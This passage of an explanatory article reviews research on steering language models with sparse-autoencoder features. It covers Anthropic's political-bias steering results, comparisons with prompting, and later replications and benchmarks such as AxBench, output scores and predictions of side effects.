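The first two features moved abortion choices a lot in the expected direction. In the immigration column, a feature about abortion shifted the answers more than five times as much as a feature about immigrants. Anthropic presents this as an off-target effect and suggests that the concepts behind the features may be correlated. That seems plausible, since opposition to abortion and opposition to immigration often go together in American politics, and a model trained on American text could have learned the connection. The immigration feature is also narrow,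 since its full description concerns foreigners taking jobs from native workers, which is only one of many reasons to oppose immigration.

According to one caption, the pro-life feature had the largest impact on anti-immigration choices. But the researchers' figures show larger effects for three other features, with 24% for political neutrality and decreases of about 25% for the other two. The pro-life result is still unexpected.

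The political neutrality feature raises both anti-abortion and anti-immigration choices. A model that normally leans left would show this apparent conservative shift as it became neutral, because a neutral model would choose each side half the time. The rise in anti-abortion choices from 32% to 50% fits this explanation well, and Anthropic reads the 50% as neutrality. The researchers give only the size of the change for immigration, so it is impossible to tell whether those choices also ended near 50%.

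Even on abortion, a score of 50% is ambiguous, because a model that had started answering at random would score the same as one that weighed both sides. The model's accuracy on MMLU makes general confusion less likely, but the researchers would need to read its written answers to find out whether it had become more balanced.

### The same questions with prompts

Other methods also have off-target effects, which makes these effects a weaker objection to feature steering. Durmus et al. ran a small comparison with prompting. They wrote five prompts about abortion and five about immigration, each telling the model what it believed, and repeated both sets of political questions under each prompt.

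| Prompt | Anti-abortion choices | Anti-immigration choices |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.05% | 40.85% |
| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| Mixed feelings about abortion | 46.5% | 34.2% |
| Generally anti-abortion | 83.0% | 51.45% |
| Strongly anti-abortion | 68.05% | 48.45% |
| Strongly pro-immigration | 38.7% | 6.4% |
| Generally pro-immigration | 29.6% | 4.3% |
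| Balanced view of immigration | 50.65% | 24.2% |
| Cautious about immigration | 51.85% | 51.9% |
| Strongly anti-immigration | 51.0% | 55.2% |

Anti-immigration choices ranged from 16.3% to 51.45% under the abortion prompts, which never mention immigration. This 35-point spread is wider than the pro-life feature's 21.6%. The immigration prompts moved anti-abortion choices by up to 22 points. So at least some of the cross-topic effect seems to come from how the model connects political views, whether prompting or feature steering brings them up.

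A prompt that assigns one opinion may lead the model to infer the rest of a person's politics. This would explain why the anti-abortion prompts produced more opposition to immigration than most of the others. It does not explain why opposition to immigration reached 40.85% with the strongest prompt for abortion rights, far more than with the milder one. The "strongly" anti-abortion prompt also led to fewer anti-abortion choices than the "generally" anti-abortion one, so stronger wording did not always have a stronger effect on the intended topic.

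The researchers conclude that neither feature steering nor prompting is clearly better. They tried only ten prompts and did not match the strength of the prompts to that of the steering factors, so the comparison can't show which method has fewer side effects for the same intended change. They also did not compare features with ordinary steering vectors.

### Limits and proposed changes to the method

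Anthropic concludes that feature steering "may not yet be a reliable way to achieve targeted changes" and that anyone deploying a steered model would first need to evaluate it carefully. Multiple-choice tests capture only a narrow part of what a model does, so the researchers suggest having people compare steered models' written answers instead. They studied 29 features out of millions, all from one SAE. A larger SAE might give more specific features with fewer side effects, but they did not test this.

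Some of the trouble may come from how the researchers steered the model. They changed its activity on the user's question as well as on its own reply, so it may misread the question before it starts to answer. Steering only the reply would avoid that. The researchers also worry that adding a large constant puts the model in "ungrammatical" internal states, and they propose three alternatives. They describe these in words, but the first two are easy to write in the notation for clamping, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, $\mathbf{u}$ the feature's direction and $a$ its current activation.

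Multiplicative steering rescales a feature that is already active by some constant $k$:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (k-1)\,a\,\mathbf{u}$$

Multiplying a feature's activation $a$ changes nothing where the feature is off, because $a$ is zero there. A multiplicative version of Golden Gate Claude would probably not have brought the bridge into pretzel recipes. But multiplication cannot introduce a concept that the text has not already activated, so it cannot make a model raise other perspectives unprompted.

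Projective steering removes everything that lies along the feature's direction:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{u}$$

This goes further than clamping the feature to zero, because it also removes what other features contribute along the same direction. That could help if several correlated features carry a bias, but it could also damage unrelated features that point partly the same way.

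In conditional steering, the researcher modifies one feature only when another is active. For example, a system could raise the "Multiple perspectives" feature only when a feature for age stereotypes is active, leaving answers to chemistry questions unchanged. Anthropic did not test any of these methods in the post.

### Reducing bias with steering vectors

In *Shifting Perspectives* (2025), Siddique, Khalid and colleagues took up the same problem with steering vectors rather than SAE features. They built a separate vector for each of eight BBQ categories in Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model. To make each vector, they took the main direction of difference between the model's activations on 300 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether the answer was the more or less stereotyped one. They tuned the steering layer and strength on further BBQ questions, then tested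 on 600 new ones per category.

Steering raised average accuracy on BBQ by 12.8 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for a prompt asking for fair answers and 6.2 for fine-tuning on the same data. Accuracy improved most on questions about age, from 40.5% to 67.3%. Steering also reduced general ability the least, lowering the MMLU score from 50.7% to 46.8%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 27.3%.

Siddique and colleagues built and tuned their vectors on BBQ, so it is a favourable test of the vectors. The average gain was 8.3 points on a second bias test and only about 1 point on a third, StereoSet, where the religion vector made the score worse. The religion vector also did worse on BBQ than all three alternatives. The gains are in accuracy rather than bias score, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figures. The study also doesn't establish whether a vector for one category shifts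 bias in another, as Anthropic's gender feature did.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, tested something close to projective steering. They found a direction for gender in eight open models and subtracted each input's projection onto it, so inputs with a stronger gender signal received a larger correction. The models had to name the gender in a sentence, and the bias score measured how far they favoured female or male words. The score fell in every model, from between 0.49 and 0.65 to between 0.02 and 0.37. However, half of the sentences still contained explicitly gendered words, so some of the fall may come from models losing the ability to report a stated gender rather than becoming less biased.

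An improved score can hide this kind of damage. Raedler, Li and colleagues, in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, compared steering against social bias in pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, and in fine-tuned ones. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, and the aggregate metrics masked the difference. Raedler and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning compresses a model's activity into fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap and steering against one also affects the others. If so, the problem would affect most of the models people use, including Claude 3 Sonnet, since companies fine-tune their chat models before release.

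## Replications, choice of features and comparison with prompting

Researchers outside Anthropic can't access Claude 3 Sonnet's internal activity, so they have tested feature steering on smaller open models with public SAEs. Steering works on these models too, but it needs careful tuning, and a one-line instruction in the prompt usually works better.

### Finding a usable strength

In November 2025, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the Eiffel Tower instead of the bridge. The SAE for layer 15, near the middle of the model, had one clear Eiffel Tower feature, with a maximum activation of 4.77. Activation vectors at that layer have a typical length of about 15. Anthropic's factor of 10 would mean adding a vector of length 47.7, more than three times that. Strengths above about 20 almost always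 produced gibberish. The best strength was about twice the feature's maximum, or roughly half the typical length of the activation vector.

Even that value didn't suit every question. At a strength of 8, the model said it was a large metal structure when asked "Who are you?", but steering had no obvious effect on its answer to a request for business ideas. At 11, the business ideas mentioned the tower, but the answer to "Who are you?" broke down into repetition.

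It is unclear why Claude could tolerate a factor of 10. A multiple of a feature's maximum doesn't show how large the change is relative to the rest of the activation vector, so the same factor can be mild in one model and overwhelming in another.

Clamping the Eiffel Tower feature made the model mention the tower more than adding the vector did, with no loss of fluency. The average result in *AxBench* was the opposite. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features at once, spread over four layers, barely improved on steering one. This is weak evidence against the guess by Templeton and colleagues that single features need extreme values because the features that are usually active with them are not. The evidence is indirect because the eight features may have been near-duplicates in different layers, while the guess was about different features active together in one layer.

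Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, which accompanied a public steering demo in September 2024, describes a similar pattern. Raising one feature was usually enough, even when other features responded to much the same text, but suppressing a behaviour often required lowering several. The company's researchers suspect that the model can restore a single suppressed feature from the remaining ones.

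### Scoring a steered answer

The Eiffel Tower experiment borrowed its scoring from *AxBench*. A language model grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether it includes the concept ($c$), whether it follows the instruction ($i$) and whether it is fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{i}+\frac{1}{f}}$$

If any grade is 0, the score is 0. The only other possible scores are 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.

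Over 400 prompts, adding the Eiffel Tower direction gave average grades of 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of those averages is about 1.0, but the reported score is 0.44 because the harmonic mean is taken for each answer and then averaged. Suppose one answer praises the tower in broken text and gets grades of 2, 1 and 0, while another follows the instruction fluently but ignores the tower and gets 0, 2 and 2. The average grades are 1, 1.5 and 1, but both answers score 0 because each has a grade of 0.

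An average of 0.44 means that at least 56% of the answers failed completely on one of the three points, since the lowest score above zero is 1. The unsteered model scored 1.67 when given a system prompt with an instruction to mention the Eiffel Tower in every reply. Clamping, sampling less randomly and penalizing repeated words all improved the steered model, but it still did worse than the prompted one.

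### A second replication

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated parts of "Scaling Monosemanticity" on Llama 3.1 8B, using Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs. They call their method clamping, although it adds to a feature's activation instead of setting it to a fixed value. They reproduced the basic results. A coffee feature in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and raising its activation changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

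Other features behaved less predictably. Raising a tennis feature to a strength of 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at a strength of 5 but hot tea at 6. A feature in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee" but responded to the letters "coff". When the researchers lowered it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin".

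The coffin result shows that the label is wrong, and steering helped to expose the error. The tennis and tea results are harder to interpret because they come from single sampled completions. If baseball and soccer were about equally likely without steering, even weak steering could swap them. Ronge and colleagues present the failures as examples and don't report how often they occur. They argue that a few easily found failures are enough to worry anyone who wants to use steering for safety.

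The researchers also found it hard to choose between features by label. Layer 18 alone had five features about coffee. They picked ten words to suit each label, but a feature often responded more strongly to words chosen for another label. Another feature, supposedly about climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

### The dispute over AxBench

*AxBench* compared steering with prompting on a much larger scale, using 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts were the labels of SAE features, so each had a feature that supposedly matched it. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths on ten instructions, choosing the best strength on half of the instructions and scoring it on the other half. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept in every answer.

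Prompting averaged 0.894 and SAE features 0.165. Contrast vectors, built from labelled examples, reached 0.239. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small addition to the weights, reached 0.615.

Another method, ReFT-r1, scored 0.543. Like feature steering, it adds one direction at one layer, but it learns that direction from labelled examples of the concept. A single direction can therefore score more than three times as high as the SAE features did, which suggests that the features themselves were the main weakness.

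The researchers partly blamed the labels, which were written by an automated system and often described particular words instead of broader ideas. When they replaced each feature with the one that best detected the concept in labelled text, the average fell slightly, to 0.157, so a feature that detects a concept well may still be poor at producing it.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, responded by selecting features for their effect on the output. Their "output score" starts from the feature's decoder direction. Passing this direction through the model's final step, which converts activations into token scores, gives the 20 tokens that the feature promotes most directly. The researchers then amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," and find whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions.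 If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary contains $|V|$ tokens, then

$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

The score is close to 1 if amplifying the feature makes one of its expected words almost certain. A feature in layer 8 of a Gemma model that fires on the word "primary" scored almost zero. At high strength, it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 that promotes the word "hair" scored 0.81, and at a suitable strength the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

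High output scores were most common in the later layers. Features in the middle layers, where Anthropic placed its SAEs, generally scored low. They may still be useful for steering, because the score is higher for features that promote particular words. A feature for flattery could change a whole answer without making any one word much more likely.

The table gives scores on the larger Gemma model, with 9 billion parameters:

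| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (*AxBench*) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (*AxBench*) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (*AxBench*) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE features (*AxBench*) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, unfiltered (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output scores of at least 0.1 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement from filtering features, measured against the original *AxBench* scores. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the gain is 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Filtering out a weak feature also removes its concept from the average, while the other methods are still scored on every concept. The result is good evidence that the output score identifies features that steer well, but weaker evidence that SAEs can match supervised methods on any concept a user might want.

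In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved the labels instead. They used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag each post by topic. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active, then looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They kept up to 50 matches per forum and clamped those features in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, choosing a strength for each one.

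On several forums, the relabelled features scored close to the LoRA result from *AxBench*, though still below prompting. But the tags, such as "baseball" or "alcohol", are simpler than many of the original labels, and prompting also scored higher with them. LoRA might have too, but it was scored only on the original concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen also filtered features by output score, which helped only modestly, so most of their gain seems to come from better matches between features and labels.

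In one of their examples of a successful score, the model had the alcohol feature clamped up. It correctly translated "good evening" into French, then warned the user to drink responsibly, and the grader gave the answer 1.5 out of 2. The grader could also be too strict. Asked to clarify the sentence "The chicken is ready to eat" under a "cavalry" feature, the model began its answer with a hungry horse, but the grader found no trace of the concept.

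The same method did not steer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct well with the Llama Scope SAEs, so some of the fragility that Ronge and colleagues saw may come from those SAEs.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best strategy, partly because an SAE can split one concept across several features. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses the geometry of features to predict how hard they are to steer. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the features tested at layer 20 failed to respond within the range of strengths tried, compared with 46% at layer 36. Later layers may contain more features that promote specific words, but steering at those layers can require much greater strength.

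### When the label fits only part of the range

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering with the feature at one strength and seeing whether the output fits. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested a range of strengths, steered several features together and compared the results with those from random directions.

One feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B was labeled as representing disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The researchers asked the model questions about its identity and collected 96 answers at each steering strength. Without steering, 87.5% of the answers contained a disclaimer. Raising the feature reduced that share to 34.4% at a strength of 500 and to zero at 1,000, although it should have stayed high given the label. At 500, the model instead answered like a contemplative philosopher.

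Most of those answers were repetitive, however, and only 12 of the 96 passed the researchers' test for intact text. Pushing down a feature in Gemma 2 2B left nearly 89% of the answers intact. Disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the model spoke as "we" in every answer, up from 5.6%. The feature's label predicts the drop in disclaimers but not the "we". The result that contradicts a label more clearly therefore comes from the model whose text was more damaged.

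Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also screened 50 Qwen features for similar switches and found no other convincing case. They do not estimate how common the problem is.

Their comparison with random directions bears on whether the damage from steering depends only on how much the activations are changed. When they suppressed three Qwen features together, some recipes for tomato soup kept their layout but were filled with meaningless codes. Such codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers across all prompts, compared with 6 of 2,400 when random changes distorted the activations by the same amount. Suppressing other sets of three features never produced these codes in 360 answers, though it often damaged the text in other ways.

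The usual automatic checks for broken text, which flag very short answers or a word repeated many times in a row, can miss such damage. They passed some sets of answers whose vocabulary was only about a third as varied as normal. A study that relies on these checks may therefore overstate the range of usable steering strengths.

### Predicting side effects

The bias experiments found off-target effects by running extra tests after steering. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asked whether measurements that take little compute could identify troublesome features beforehand. For 300 features in each of four open models, Duan added the feature's decoder vector once, at the last token of a passage, and measured "stability" and "collateral spread". Stability is how consistently adding the vector changes the model's predictions in the same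 direction across passages. Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than a small threshold, divided by the size of the effect on the output.

The reasoning starts from an approximation for small pushes. If $u_j$ is the activation of a later feature and $\mathbf{h}$ the residual stream, then adding $\alpha\,\mathbf{d}$ changes it by about

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\,\nabla_{\mathbf{h}}u_j\cdot\mathbf{d}$$

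The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{h}}u_j$ is the direction in which the later feature is most sensitive. A steering direction that overlaps with many such gradients will disturb many features. Duan therefore measured how closely each decoder vector resembles its neighbours, along with how often the feature fires, which features fire with it and how directly it affects the output tokens. A regression model used measurements like these to rank features it had not seen, and Duan then steered with the features it predicted to be clean or messy:

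| Model | Stability, clean / messy | Collateral spread, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.486 / 4.010 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.682 / 0.707 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 / 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 / 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 / 0.281 |

The predictions helped in every model, but they improved both measures only in GPT-2. In Llama, the features predicted to be clean had about a quarter less collateral spread. The most useful measurement varied between models, so anyone using this method would have to fit it again for each model and SAE.

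Stability in the two larger models was only about 0.2, even for the supposedly clean features, so the same push changed the output quite differently from one passage to the next. Duan also used much gentler steering than Anthropic's clamps, and in GPT-2 the advantage in collateral spread weakened when Duan doubled the strength. A count of disturbed features also isn't enough to predict which behaviours will change. A gender feature could have a count high enough to seem risky, with no indication that steering it would raise age bias.

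### Steering as a test

In much of this later work, researchers use steering to study features and have little expectation of controlling a product with it. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and think this makes it less useful in production, but they still value it as an experiment. A label based on text may reflect a quirk of the dataset. If raising the feature's activation also makes the model write about the labelled topic, there is causal evidence for the label.

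Ronge and colleagues also want researchers to concentrate on how features affect the output. They compare this to drug trials, which can establish a medicine's benefits and side effects before anyone fully understands how it works. By that standard, a single successful demonstration is not enough, because a trial also has to measure how often the treatment fails.

Goodfire offered one of the few public tools for steering with SAE features. Its demo let people chat with Llama 3 8B while adjusting features, but limited each feature to plus or minus its highest recorded activation, far below the strengths in Anthropic's experiments. In February 2026, Goodfire announced, without giving a reason, that it had deprecated both the demo and the programming interface for its SAEs.
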